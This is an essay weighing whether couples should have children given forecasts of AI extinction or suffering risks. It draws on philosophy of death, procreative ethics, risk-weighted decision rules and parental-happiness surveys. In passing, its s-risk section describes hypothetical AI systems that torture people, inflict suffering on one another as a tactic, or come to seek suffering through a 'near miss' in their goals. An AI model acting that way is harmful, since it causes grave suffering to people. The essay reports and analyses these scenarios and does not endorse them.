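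Frick's other reply, taken from David DeGrazia, is that parents mostly expose their children to harm rather than impose it on them. We don't blame parents for exposing a child to bullying, illness and heartbreak by sending them to school, because school also does the child a lot of good. If AI killed the girl, her parents would have exposed her to the danger, but other people would have built the thing that killed her. That affects who should feel guilty, though it matters less as the danger grows. We would blame parents who sent their child to a school they thought had an even chance of burning down with everyone inside, at least if they could have kept her at home. But parents can only keep a child out of danger from AI by not having her.

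### What an early death takes away

On the deprivation account, death is bad for someone because of the good life it takes away from them. The girl's death can therefore be a tragedy even if her ten years were good for her, because she would otherwise have lived to 80 and so loses 70 years. This account is the usual answer to Epicurus, who thought that death could not be bad for the person who dies, because by the time it happens nobody is left for it to be bad for.

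McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, points out that if we count only the good life lost, the worst time to die is immediately after beginning to exist. He finds it hard to believe that a 28-week-old fetus suffers a greater misfortune by dying than a teenager does. On his theory, the time-relative interest account, the size of the misfortune also depends on how strongly memory, character, intention and the like connect the individual who dies to their later self. A newborn has almost no such connections to the adult it would become, so its interest in that adult's life is weak.

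Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a newborn's psychological connection to its future is on average 5% of full strength and a ten-year-old's is 50%:

newborn: 80 years lost × 0.05 = 4

ten-year-old: 70 years lost × 0.5 = 35

The newborn loses more years, but on McMahan's account the ten-year-old suffers a much greater misfortune.

Jacob Nebel tests this intuition with a case in which an asteroid may kill everyone tomorrow, including Ziggy, who has only just begun to exist, and Addie, who is twenty. Both would otherwise live very good lives and die at 80. Many people think that the asteroid would be worse for Addie, even though Ziggy would lose twenty more years. But if both faced nothing but misery until 80, Nebel thinks that dying tomorrow would clearly be better for Ziggy than for Addie, because it would spare him more misery. McMahan's account has trouble explaining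 this, because it implies that Addie would also have the stronger interest in avoiding future suffering. Addie already has plans that her death would frustrate, but Ziggy doesn't, and Nebel suggests that many of the good things in life are good for us only once we are mature enough to have plans, hopes and desires.

If extinction comes ten years after a birth rather than ten days, the child gets more good life, but the death is probably a greater misfortune. That does not make it worse to have a child who will die at ten than one who will die in infancy. Both accounts measure the girl's death against the longer life she would have had if she had not died. This is the wrong comparison for her parents' choice, because they cannot give her that longer life. They can only choose between having her, with whatever life the world then allows, and not having her at all.

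The years a child loses by dying early should not be subtracted from the good years she lives. If she lives ten good years instead of 80, the total is already 70 years lower, and subtracting those 70 years again counts them twice. The result, minus 60, would imply that she should never have been born. The same calculation would imply that a person who lived happily to 30 and lost 50 years would have been better off unborn, which hardly anyone believes.

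McMahan calls the girl's interest in staying alive a dependent interest, because it will exist only if her parents create her. Such interests can still matter. If a child would certainly suffer terribly, their interest in avoiding that suffering is also dependent, and it is a very good reason not to have the child. But if frustrating an interest in living longer were alone enough to make creating someone wrong, it would have been wrong to create nearly all of us, because most people would like more life than they get.

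If parents postpone having a child until the danger has passed, they will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Waiting therefore does not give a longer life to the child they would have had earlier. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It may still be better to wait and have a child who will probably live longer.

### Is childhood only a preparation?

If the point of childhood is to become an adult, ten good years may be worth less than they seem. A child who died at ten would have spent their whole life preparing, like a musician who practises for ten years and dies before the first concert.

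The political philosopher Anca Gheaus argues against the traditional philosophical view of children as unfinished adults in her 2015 paper "Unfinished Adults and Defective Children". She thinks children have some valuable abilities to a higher degree than adults do. Adults are often less curious and less imaginative, so we could just as well call them defective children. She also thinks a period of experimenting before settling into a stable self is valuable in itself. On her view, children can have good lives whether we judge a life by its pleasures, satisfied desires or other valuable things it contains.

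Sarah Hannan disagrees, arguing that childhood is bad for children overall because they reason poorly about what to do, have no settled identity, need other people to control them, and are extremely vulnerable to those people. She also doubts that childhood has special goods, since adults can play and explore too. If Hannan is right, a full lifespan matters more than Wise allows, because adulthood makes up for having been a child, and the girl would die before it could.

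I doubt that being dominated by her parents is enough to make a child's life not worth living. It is regrettable compared with being a free adult, but most seven-year-olds don't make that comparison while they play. In the forum debate, the person who asked whether it was too late for children said that the joy of childhood seemed inseparable from hope for the future. Several parents flatly disagreed, and one remembered enjoying books and games without ever thinking about the future.

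A childhood that would be good while it lasted is enough to defend having the girl. Gheaus does not show that a childhood is as good as a whole life, and a person can think childhood is wonderful and also that it is terrible to get nothing else.

### A decent chance

Parents may owe their child more than a life that is barely better than nothing. In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) argue that people should try not to have children unless they can give them a decent chance of a good life. They think the birth is otherwise unfair to the child, even if the child is glad to be alive.

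The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that creating a child who prefers existing cannot be unfair to that child, because the child cannot claim that the parents should have refrained. Bonnie Steinbock and Ron McClamrock answer with the story of a district attorney who frames an innocent person to further a career. The victim gets the conviction overturned, writes a book about it and becomes rich and famous. Even if the victim is delighted with how things turned out, the district attorney treated them unfairly. I think this is right, but the district attorney showed complete disregard for someone who already existed, which is hardly true of a couple who agonise over the risks to their future child.

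Their principle is the best version of the unfairness argument for people worried about AI, because it makes the size of the risk matter. It also fits the way many parents think. But it is hard to decide what counts as a decent chance, as their own examples show.

One is Huntington's disease, which usually appears between the ages of 35 and 50 and destroys the body and mind over 15 to 20 years. The folk singer Arlo Guthrie, whose father died of it, had a 50% risk of developing it himself and had children anyway. The paper puts the risk to each of his children at 50%, but that is only right if he carried the gene. Before he knew, it was

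0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25%.

Some philosophers think that people at risk of passing on Huntington's disease should not have children. Steinbock and McClamrock are more sympathetic to Woody Guthrie, who had the disease. He could have reasoned that his own life had been very good and that the disease would not make him regret it.

They are much stricter about women with HIV, concluding that it was wrong for them to conceive knowingly under the conditions of the time. Such a woman then had a 20–30% chance of passing the virus to her baby, and more than half of infected children died before the age of seven. A 20–30% chance of dying young is well within the range that worried AI researchers now predict, but the verdict may not carry over, because it was not based only on the years lost. Infected children were often ill for much of their lives, and many had dying parents who could not look after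 them. A child who dies in an AI catastrophe might have been healthy and well cared for until then.

The case also turned out differently than they expected. Within about two years of their paper, combination drug therapy began to turn HIV into a condition that people could live with for decades, and treatment during pregnancy now prevents nearly all transmission to babies. Some children whose prospects looked hopeless in 1994 are alive today. Forecasts about AI could also be too pessimistic, or they could be too optimistic.

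On a stricter view, a child has a right to grow up. *Wrongful Life*, a philosophical paper on whether parents can wrong a child by creating them, sets out the reasoning. Someone violates a child's right to something if they knowingly and avoidably put her in a situation where she cannot enjoy it, or cannot reasonably be expected to. So parents violate a child's right if they create her knowing that she will never enjoy it. Whether this applies to AI depends almost entirely on how likely extinction is. Parents who think there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade can reasonably expect their child to grow up, but parents who are nearly certain of it cannot.

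Even for those parents, I'm not sure the right exists in the form the argument needs. It is a good rule that nobody should deprive a child of her adulthood, but if someone else is going to do that, it is less obvious that her parents should not have her at all, since she would then have no childhood either.

### When half of all children died

Forum members often point out that through most of history about half of all children died before age 15. If a 50% chance of dying before adulthood were a good reason not to have a child, almost nobody should have had children until industrial times. Most people find that absurd, so they conclude that a 50% risk can't be a good enough reason.

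The numbers support this argument. If there is a 50% chance of extinction spread evenly over the next twenty years, a child born now has a 62.5% chance of reaching 15, ignoring all other causes of death. That is better than a typical child's chance in the past. With a 10% risk over ten years, the chance is 90%. The odds are clearly worse than in the past only with an estimate like Marcus Williams's 70% within three years, which assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

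However, the deaths would come at different ages. In the past, roughly a quarter of all babies died in their first year, so about half of the children who died before 15 were infants. If a risk were spread evenly over twenty years, a much smaller share of the children who died would be infants. If McMahan is right, the average death would therefore be a greater misfortune than in the past. But the children would, on average, have lived longer before they died, and many children in the past died of painful diseases.

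Using our ancestors as a moral example is also problematic because they had much less control over whether they had children, and many depended on their children for labour and for support in old age. We might excuse them for taking a risk that we would not excuse in a couple with reliable contraception and a pension. I still find it very hard to believe that a medieval couple who wanted a child, and would have loved it, wronged that child by having it. If they didn't, the risk of an early death is not enough by itself to make having a child unfair.

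An antinatalist on the forum objected that these parents did not expect their children to die. Any of the children might die of illness, but their parents assumed they would grow up and have children of their own. The antinatalist wrote that nobody sets out to create a child they know will die of cancer at ten.

This is only partly true. If half of all children died, a couple with four children could expect to lose about two, but they didn't know which two, so they could hope for each child. Parents with a 50% p(doom) are in much the same position today. They don't know that their child will die, so they can hope too. The objection is much stronger against someone who is almost certain that everyone will be dead in ten years. Few parents in history knew anything like that about a child before conceiving it, so the comparison doesn't help someone that certain, who has to rely on Wise's claim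 that ten happy years are worth having.

Extinction is also different because it would kill all the children at once. If each of those four children had an independent 50% chance of dying, the chance that all four died was 1 in 16, and so was the chance that all four lived. With a 50% risk of extinction, parents would lose either all their children or none. That could make a huge difference to the parents, but each child's chance of dying is the same.

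One forum member thought that dying at the same time as everyone else made a difference to the child as well. A child who dies of cancer has a shorter life than her peers, while a child who dies in an extinction lives as long as everyone else her age. If unfairness means getting less than your peers, the second child has not been treated unfairly. But she still gets much less than her grandparents did, and she loses as many years as she would have if she had died alone, so I don't think it would console her much that everyone else died too.

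### Asking the children

Some parents have asked their children. Wise's older children said they were glad to be alive. Around the start of 2024, a parent on the forum reported that two children, aged 9 and 7, had said they were very glad to have been born, even if everyone died in the next few years.

These are probably the same two children. *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Futureproofing Your Child*, a New York magazine article from October 2025, gives the ages of Wise's three children as 4, 9 and 11, which fits the older two being 7 and 9 nearly two years earlier. So the evidence seems to be one conversation in one family, where the children were answering the people they would least want to disappoint. Wise also writes that her children don't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic.

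One of her readers wrote that they wished they had never been born, and that millions of others felt the same. Another replied that this was millions out of billions. Benatar would not find that reply persuasive, because he thinks people systematically overestimate how good their lives are. A third reader wondered what survivors of the atomic bombings and their children would say.

Even a perfect survey could not show that it is right to create a child. McMahan gives the example of a woman of 60 who would have had a better life if she had gone to a different university. She is glad that she didn't, because otherwise she would never have met the people she loves. Her gladness is rational, but it doesn't show that she chose the right university. He also notes that if a person's later gladness at having been born gave us a moral reason to create them, it would also give us a moral reason not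 to use contraception.

The children's answers can show that they are enjoying their lives, and that thinking about an early end, as far as they understand it, doesn't spoil this for them. That supports Wise's claim that a short life can be worth living, though we would most expect such answers from cheerful children in a loving home, like these two.

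## What if the future could be far worse than death, or far better than life today?

Julia Wise's defence of having children assumes that the worst AI could do to them is kill them. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, she tells readers who are undecided about having children to think more about dystopia and torture, which she herself finds very hard to think about. In the discussion of the blogger who expected never to raise a family, the parent of a two-year-old also made an exception for such outcomes. This parent thought even two years of life would be worthwhile for a child, unless the parents strongly feared something of that kind.

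A life of ten happy years may be worth having, so a couple could think a short life is no injustice to their child. They could still decide against having a child because of a small chance of something much worse, such as decades of torture, which would not be worth living through.

### How AI could cause lasting suffering

Researchers call these dangers s-risks, short for suffering risks. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) defines them as events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far.

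Most of the scenarios are not about human children. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes trillions of artificial minds doing computational work under terrible conditions, if such minds can feel. Baumann's example is an AI that predicts how people will behave in a conflict by simulating them in so much detail that the simulated people suffer. One forum member pointed out that a thousand copies of today's Earth would count as an s-risk under common definitions, although nobody on them would be worse off than people are now. The probability of an s-risk is therefore different from a child's chance of having a terrible life, as p(doom) is from a child's chance of dying young.

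A few scenarios could affect a child born now. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes a sadistic or vengeful dictator who uses advanced technology to make people suffer. If the regime were stable, this could continue indefinitely. AI systems with conflicting goals might also inflict suffering as a tactic against one another, even if none had suffering as a goal in itself.

One strange possibility is a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in making an AI care about people. Most goals that an AI could have don't involve suffering, so an AI whose goals came out completely wrong would probably not try to cause any. But in a near miss, suffering would already matter to the AI, and one mistake could make it seek suffering instead of avoiding it. OpenAI once had a harmless version of this problem, when a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people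 rated poorly instead of minimising them.

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely any of this is. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, acknowledges this on its page *‘S-risks’*, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni agrees about the worst s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his guide, works on reducing these risks, so it has little motive to play them down. Baumann argues that the probability is still not negligible, because s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways and factory farming is a precedent on a smaller scale. Some researchers have put s-risks nearly level with extinction from AI, but an estimate that includes animals and artificial minds is little guide to the risk for a human child.

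The forum discussion *Seeking Estimates for P(Hell)* is closer to what a parent would want to know, though its estimates are guesses and there is little other evidence. One participant thought it very unlikely that AI would torture humans, because it could achieve almost any goal more effectively in other ways. Another thought the most likely cause was people using AI to make the worst threats they could think of. A third gave a probability of more than one in a million that an AI designed to do what humanity would want on reflection would torture people as an end in itself.

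### Multiplying and adding

The standard way to deal with uncertain outcomes is to rank options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) explains this practice and then criticises it.

Suppose we measure a child's life in good years, with never existing as zero. An ordinary life of 80 years is worth 70, because even a happy person has some bad times. A life that ends early is worth 10. The probabilities below are invented, and the 1% chance of a terrible life is far higher than the estimates above would support.

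| The child's life | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 70 | 56 |
| Ends early | 19% | 10 | 1.9 |
| Terrible | 1% | *T* | 0.01 × *T* |

The expected value is 57.9 + 0.01*T*, which is negative only if *T* is below −5,790.

For an 80-year life to be that bad, each year would have to be about 72 times as bad as a good year is good. If each year were only ten times as bad, the misery would have to last 579 years. Growing up poor and frightened under a dictator would not be nearly bad enough. The calculation counts against having the child only if the suffering is almost unimaginably intense, or if technology keeps people alive for centuries in order to hurt them. If the chance of a terrible life were one in a million, *T* would have to be below about −58 million.

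Unfortunately, the people who worry about superintelligence do think it could keep people alive that long, and that it could make them very happy. The blogger thought AI would probably kill everyone, but he saw some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years. Because of that chance, he calculated that his expected lifespan was in the billions of years.

A one in a million chance of a billion good years adds 1,000 to the child's expected value, about 17 times as much as everything else in the example. A one in a million chance of a billion terrible years, each ten times as bad as a good year is good, subtracts 10,000:

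58 + 1,000 − 10,000 = −8,942

But if the chance of the very good life is one in 50,000, it adds 20,000 instead:

58 + 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,058

A change in a probability that nobody can measure has turned the answer from a firm no to a firm yes. The risk of extinction now hardly matters. Even if every child who avoided both extremes were certain to die at ten, the total would fall by only 48. A couple who began by worrying about a 10% p(doom) would end up deciding on the basis of two numbers they had more or less made up.

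### Refusing to let tiny probabilities decide

Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny probability controls a decision because the stakes are enormous. *Exceeding Expectations* points out that the expected-value rule could require us to give up enormous benefits today for a 10⁻³⁰ chance of an astronomical payoff, which even committed utilitarians may find hard to accept.

The obvious solution is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but it is hard to say where the cut-off should be. People who work on aviation safety and asteroid defence take one-in-a-million risks seriously. Baumann's point about unrelated causes creates another problem. If a terrible life could come about in a hundred separate ways, each with a one in 100,000 chance, a parent with a cut-off of one in 10,000 would dismiss all of them, although their combined probability is about one in 1,000.

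A similar problem arises when someone is unsure which moral theory is correct. A theory they think only 1% likely can dominate their decision because it assigns such extreme values. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) finds that choosing by the median completely avoids this problem, known as fanaticism. If we judged the child's prospects by the median outcome, which is an ordinary life, we would ignore a 1% chance of a terrible life, however bad it was. But we would also ignore a 30% chance, which no decent parent would do.

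*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a different rule, called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some of them. Considered on their own, neither option in the example dominates the other, because having the child carries a 1% chance of falling below zero and having no child has no chance of rising above it. The couple could therefore reasonably do either, which seems sensible but won't help them choose.

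Someone who thinks utopia is fairly likely still has reason to weigh the possibility of a future far better than life today. The blogger imagined a button that would kill him with 60% probability and give him billions of years in utopia with 15% probability. Under the expected-value rule, he should press it, but he said he would be very scared to. One of his readers would refuse any button that carried any chance of a thousand years of torture, even if it gave a 99.99% chance of utopia.

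### Being cautious on the child's behalf

That reader may simply be very averse to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, discuss a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets a rational person give extra weight to the worse outcomes. The weight of an outcome with value *x* is

*r*(chance of *x* or better) − *r*(chance of better than *x*)

where *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is just the expected-value rule. For a moderately cautious person, *r*(*p*) might be *p*². In the example, the weights become:

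ordinary life: 0.8² = 0.64

early death: 0.99² − 0.8² = 0.3401

terrible life: 1² − 0.99² = 0.0199

The 1% chance now counts almost twice as much, and the total turns negative if *T* is below about −2,420. Moderate caution makes a difference, but the terrible life still has to be extraordinarily bad for the total to be negative.

Caution has a much bigger effect on the extremes. A one in a million chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of about two in a million, while a one in a million chance of the best outcome gets a weight of one in a trillion. A billion good years add 0.001 to the total, while a billion terrible years subtract 20,000. If both extremes are very unlikely, a cautious parent will therefore decide against having a child. But a 15% chance of utopia would still get a weight of 2.25%, easily enough to outweigh a one in a million chance of torture in this example.

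Buchak thinks that when we take risks for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable one. Parents can't know the attitude of a child they haven't conceived, so this rule would make them very cautious. Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh see no good reason to favour cautious attitudes, and they show that deferring to a future child's attitude can lead to absurd results. In their example, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, with equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, or a different child in her stable thirties, who will certainly be satisfied. The first would grow up to hate risk and the second to love it. Each child's attitude favours having had the other, so if the woman should defer to her child's attitude, she makes the wrong choice either way.

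The most cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Häyry (2022), in *Children into this world?*, argues that uncertainty is a good reason not to have children, especially if the parents have reasonable doubts about the child's quality of life. In an earlier article, Häyry reasoned that it is rational not to have a child, because not having one is worth zero for the child and having one might be worth less than zero. Magnusson (2022), in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*, replies that by this standard we should also give up driving, flying and surgery. He thinks the rule makes sense only for people who cannot estimate probabilities, and that parents usually can.

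That second reply is weaker for AI because nobody knows the probabilities. The first still holds. A child could also be kidnapped and tortured in a world without AI, so anyone who treats the mere possibility of a terrible life as decisive should never have wanted children.

### Giving suffering priority

Some people think suffering matters more than happiness, and not just because they dislike risk. DiGiovanni distinguishes views on which a lot of happiness can make up for a little suffering from views on which no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering.

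The moderate views also lower the value of ordinary lives. Suppose the ordinary life worth 70 consists of 75 units of good and 5 of bad. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, that life is worth 75 − 50 = 25. If it counts fifteen times as much, the life is worth nothing. A parent who gives suffering enough weight for a remote risk to settle the question may find that ordinary lives no longer look worth creating. The stricter views avoid this by giving priority only to the worst suffering, but they share the problem with Häyry's rule, since every birth carries some risk of such suffering.

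The procreation asymmetry better explains why the two extremes might deserve different treatment. On this view, the fact that a life would be miserable is a reason not to create it, but the fact that a life would be happy is not a reason to create it. If the asymmetry is right, a couple can ignore the billions of good years, but the terrible life would still be a reason against having the child, and a stronger one the more likely it was.

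Someone who accepts the asymmetry still has to decide how to count the good outcomes when a couple *want* a child. If those outcomes count for nothing, the only term left in the table is 0.01*T*, which is negative however mild the misery is. Johann Frick avoids this by letting the good in a life cancel the bad, even when they are alternative outcomes for the same child. But a good year cancels a bad one for somebody who lives through both, whereas a child who is tortured for a billion years gets nothing from the utopia that might have happened instead. It is therefore less clear that the chance of utopia can cancel the chance of torture.

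### Can a parent use any of this?

The full calculation is useless for deciding whether to have children. Any couple could get the answer they wanted by changing a probability from one in a million to one in 50,000, and they could never find out that they were wrong.

Every parent already accepts some risk that their child's life will not be worth living. Erik Magnusson thinks this risk is normally extremely low and that a reasonable expectation of a good life justifies taking it, much as the benefits of flying justify the small risk of a crash. The justification fails if a mechanical fault makes a crash significantly more likely. So parents can ask whether AI makes a terrible life significantly more likely than it already was. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI will keep people alive to torture them has a very good reason not to have a child, but if they think the chance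 is one in a million, they can reasonably treat it like the other remote horrors that parents live with.

This comparison is mainly about how likely a terrible life is, but AI might also make such a life last much longer than any human misery so far. *Against Anti-natalism* argues that if we are glad our parents took the gamble, we can expect our children to be glad too, but our parents' gamble did not involve billions of years. It is not irrational for a couple to treat that length as decisive, though they would be relying on a remote possibility within an already speculative forecast.

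The reasoning also looks weaker when we apply it to people who already exist. A newborn faces the same future as a child conceived next month, so if a tiny chance of endless torture made the later child's prospects worse than nothing, it would do the same for the newborn's, and for everyone else's. Yet nobody concludes that parents should want their baby to die painlessly.

The cases do differ. The baby has an interest in going on living, and killing her would violate her rights. Even on the asymmetry, her future happiness gives us reasons to protect her, because she already exists. Adults can also choose which risks to live with, and as one forum member put it, staying alive despite a risk is different from imposing it on someone new. But the sum in the table leaves out all of these differences. Anyone who rejects what it implies about the baby is already giving other moral considerations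 more weight, and can do the same when deciding whether to have a child.

For the same reason, the sum gives nobody a reason to end their own life. Someone whose fear of AI has led to thoughts of suicide shouldn't try to decide by calculation, and needs support from other people, such as a doctor or a crisis line counsellor.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has considered a version of the argument that applies to all of humanity, in which sufficiently cautious people should prefer extinction to the risk of a long and miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that it may be more effective to try to prevent whatever would make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. That would also help people who are already alive, including children.

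## Does a short horizon change the balance for the parents?

A couple can be confident that they would not wrong a child by having one and still wonder whether it would be good for *them*. Their worry is usually about timing. Parents lose sleep, money and freedom from the start, while many of the rewards come years later, when the child can hold a conversation and eventually becomes a friend. If everyone dies in five years, the parents will have made most of the sacrifices but missed most of the rewards.

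### Do the rewards really come late?

In *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, the forum discussion where one parent explained giving up on a second child, a participant suggested estimating when the rewards of parenthood overtake the burdens and deciding from there. But even this participant thought the rewards are high from the start. The participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that new parents tend to sink into a state they can sustain for a year or three, but not indefinitely.

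The hardships of having a child begin before the birth. Luisa Rodriguez and Robert Wiblin, hosts of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a conversation about parenthood in September 2025, when Rodriguez was six months pregnant. For the first three months she had felt so sick that she couldn't work as much and mostly wanted to stay in bed. She was still extremely excited to have the baby, although she and Wiblin both doubt that a child born now will ever have an ordinary office job. If the world ended just before the birth, a woman with a pregnancy like hers would have gone through the sickness without getting to have the child.

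Having a child can feel worth it to a parent early on. One mother had expected a child to make her less happy at first, but a month after her first child was born, she felt it had already been worth it. She added that other people might feel differently.

Surveys suggest that her early happiness is fairly typical. Myrskylä and Margolis (2012), in *Happiness*, used annual surveys of 4,513 new parents in Germany and 2,689 in Britain to compare each parent's happiness before and after the birth. On average, happiness rose in the years around the first birth and then returned to its earlier level.

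These changes were small. *Parental Well-being Surrounding First Birth as a Determinant of Further Parity Progression* covers 2,016 German parents and uses a well-being scale from 0 to 10. Among parents who went on to have a second child, well-being in the year of the first birth was 0.20 points above its earlier level, and a year later it was 0.08 below that level. Among parents who stopped at one child, it was 0.12 above and then 0.18 below.

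Later childhood may be harder on parents than infancy. In a study of more than 2,200 mostly well-educated mothers, the psychologists Luthar and Ciciolla found that stress and depression were worst among mothers of children aged 12 to 14, while mothers of infants and of adult children did best (ASU News, *Moms, you think babies are tough?*, 2016). A baby born at the end of 2026 will turn 12 at the end of 2038, so parents who expect the world to end in ten years would expect to miss the years that these mothers found hardest. However, the study compared mothers of children of different ages rather than following the same mothers over time. Individual mothers also varied a lot, according to KQED's *Think mothering young kids is hard*.

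So for the average parent, the pattern is closer to an early rise in happiness followed by a dip than to years of effort rewarded late. But the average hides parents who have a terrible first year, and Myrskylä and Margolis cite research showing that depression after a birth is markedly more common among parents with less education and income. Most parents in these surveys also expected their children to grow up. Some of their happiness may have come from looking forward to that, and a parent with a high p(doom) would have less of that happiness.

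### How high would the risk have to be?

Even if the early years are hard, extinction has to be very likely to change the balance for the parents. Suppose that, compared with a year without a child, a couple value each of the first two years with one at −3 and each of the next sixteen at +1. These weights are illustrative, and those for the first two years are much lower than the surveys suggest. With no risk of extinction, the couple's total is −6 after two years, 0 after eight, and +10 after 18.

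Now let *s* be the chance that humanity survives each year, given that it has survived so far. If a year counts whenever the family is alive at the start of it, the expected total is

−3(1 + *s*) + *s*² + *s*³ + … + *s*¹⁷

To find where this equals zero, multiply it by (1 − *s*), which leaves

4*s*² − *s*¹⁸ = 3

The multiplication adds a meaningless solution at *s* = 1. The meaningful solution is about 0.88, so the expected total turns negative only if the chance of extinction exceeds about 12% a year, or about 47% within five years.

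Most of the alarming estimates are well below that. Evan Hubinger's lower bound is about 1% a year, which gives the couple an expected total of 8.5. A 50% chance of extinction over twenty years gives them 5.8. Marcus Williams's conditional estimate of 70% within three years gives them −3.7 if the danger continues at that rate.

The answer depends heavily on how bad the first two years are:

| Value of each of the first two years | Break-even with no extinction risk | Yearly risk that brings the expected total to zero | Same risk over five years |
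|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 years | 29% | 82% |
| −3 | 8 years | 12% | 47% |
| −6 | 14 years | 3.3% | 15% |

If the first two years are as bad as −6 a year, a 50% risk of extinction over twenty years makes the total slightly negative. If a parent enjoys the first two years, every year the family gets is a gain, so no extinction risk can make the total negative. Even if the +1 a year in the original example went on for ever, the break-even annual risk would rise only from 12% to about 13%, because at those rates few families would see the later years.

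### Is a child a free bet?

One forum member went further and called having a child basically a freeroll, a gambler's term for a bet that can win but can't lose. They argued that having children will be great if AI goes well, and that it won't really matter whether anyone had them if AI kills everyone, but acknowledged that there are outcomes in between.

If nothing matters in the worlds where everyone dies, that applies equally to having a child and to staying childless. Those worlds then give no reason for or against having a child, and the couple should decide as if humanity will survive. This would help a couple who already want a child, but it gives nobody else a reason to have one.

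What happens in those worlds also matters, because the parents live in them until the catastrophe. If it comes after two years, the couple in the example will have lost six points, while the mother who was glad after a month will have had two years she would not have given up.

The free bet is more convincing as an argument about regret. Another participant asked the person who started the discussion to imagine staying childless out of fear and then finding that no catastrophe came. Someone who did that could regret it for decades, whereas a couple who die at the same moment as their child have no time to regret anything. But parents can suffer a great deal before a catastrophe, or even if one never happens.

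### Living in fear for the child

A second forum member objected to the free bet, arguing that people live in much more anguish if they think their child will die as well as themselves. This member had no children and was relying on what parents say about how protective they feel.

According to Vesti.bg, Molly Kinder described keeping her children alive as a biological instinct that every parent and every animal has. The person who had asked whether it was too late to have children expected something worse, and wondered how to look at a child without mourning them from the first day.

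A parent in the same discussion replied that they didn't mourn their daughter in advance, although she will eventually die with or without AI, because there was too much else about her to celebrate. They added that they would see no reason to dwell on her death unless it was imminent, which is what people with short timelines fear. Still, some frightened parents manage to think about other things. Liz Black concentrates on her three-year-old, who sings to her and repeats her reminders to be gentle with other children.

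Fear could change the result more than the lost years do. Suppose that worrying about the child takes half a point off every year for the couple in the example, so that the first two years are worth −3.5 each and the rest +0.5. Even with no real risk, their total after 18 years would fall from 10 to 1. A yearly risk of about 1.5% would then be enough to bring the total to zero, down from 12%. That is 14% over ten years, which is close to Hubinger's estimate.

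The half point is invented, like the other weights. Nobody seems to have measured how much happiness parents lose by fearing extinction. Only the fear that having children adds should count, since people without children can also be afraid. David Krueger, for example, worried for more than 15 years without having children. The loss also depends on what parents believe rather than on the true risk. A father who is wrongly convinced that his daughter will die young still suffers the full loss of happiness, even if she lives to 80.

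Some parents may become less afraid. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that children give people hope for the future and something to protect, though he considers it very likely that AI will wipe out everything of value if people build a sufficiently powerful one reasonably soon. A couple probably can't know in advance whether a child would make them more or less afraid. But a person who already lies awake over AI forecasts has good reason to think that a baby would make the fear worse.

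### Now, later or never

A couple who are unsure could also wait. Whether this is wise depends on which future they are waiting for.

If a catastrophe comes while people are still waiting to have a child, the result for them is the same as if they had decided never to have one. They avoid pregnancy, sleepless nights and fear for a child, but miss the only years of parenthood they could have had. For this reason, the participant who recommended estimating a crossover point thought that people who are going to have children should have them sooner. A child who is already a few years old when AI starts to transform society would also need less attention at a time when the parents might have little to spare.

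If change is slow, waiting uses up fertile years. Swissinfo's *Recul des naissances*, a June 2026 article about uncertainty over AI and jobs, says that births fell after the 2008 financial crisis and some couples had children later, but that each delay raises the chance of running out of time. The future may also never look clear. The Straits Times' *Why so few babies?* describes an American couple who had planned for five years to start trying for a baby in 2025, then paused for reasons that didn't include AI: wildfires, house prices, politics and unvaccinated schoolchildren.

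Waiting does have one advantage in an ordinary future. People who became parents between 35 and 49 had the largest gains in happiness and stayed happier afterwards, according to Western University, where Margolis works. Those who became parents between 23 and 34 were back at or below their earlier level within a year or two. This doesn't prove that waiting would make a given person happier, because older parents differ from younger ones in other ways, and the sample leaves out everyone who waited and then couldn't have a child.

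If AI transforms the world for the better, a couple who have a child now could watch that child grow up with a much better life. A couple who waited might still become parents, perhaps at 60 or 100, if ageing can be reversed. Even a couple who had decided never to have children could change their minds. But having children that late depends on AI arriving soon, going well and solving infertility, and on the couple still wanting a child. There could also be limits on new people in a very rich world. One reader of *Raising children on the eve of AI* suggested bringing children up to expect only one child of their own, with frozen eggs or sperm in reserve, in case resources have to last through very long lives.

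We can use the example's original weights, leaving out the harm from fear, to see when waiting is better. We assume that the yearly chance of extinction is constant over the stated period and zero afterwards, and that a couple who wait can certainly have a child once the risk has gone. Each total covers up to 18 years of parenthood, and never having a child counts as zero.

| Danger, which then passes | Have a child now | Wait until it has passed |
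|---|---|---|
| 10% over ten years | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| 50% over twenty years | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 70% over three years | −0.1 | 3.0 |

Waiting is clearly better only when the danger is both very large and very soon. With a 10% risk over ten years, the couple gain almost nothing by waiting, and they do worse if the delay reduces their chance of having a child by more than about 2%. For most couples, a ten-year delay would reduce it by far more than that.

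### What egg freezing can and can't do

Women's fertility and the quality of their eggs decline after 35, and more steeply from about 37, according to *Fertility planning for women in medicine*. Freezing eggs stops them from ageing. American clinics carried out 2,925 freezing cycles in 2016 and 8,828 in 2023.

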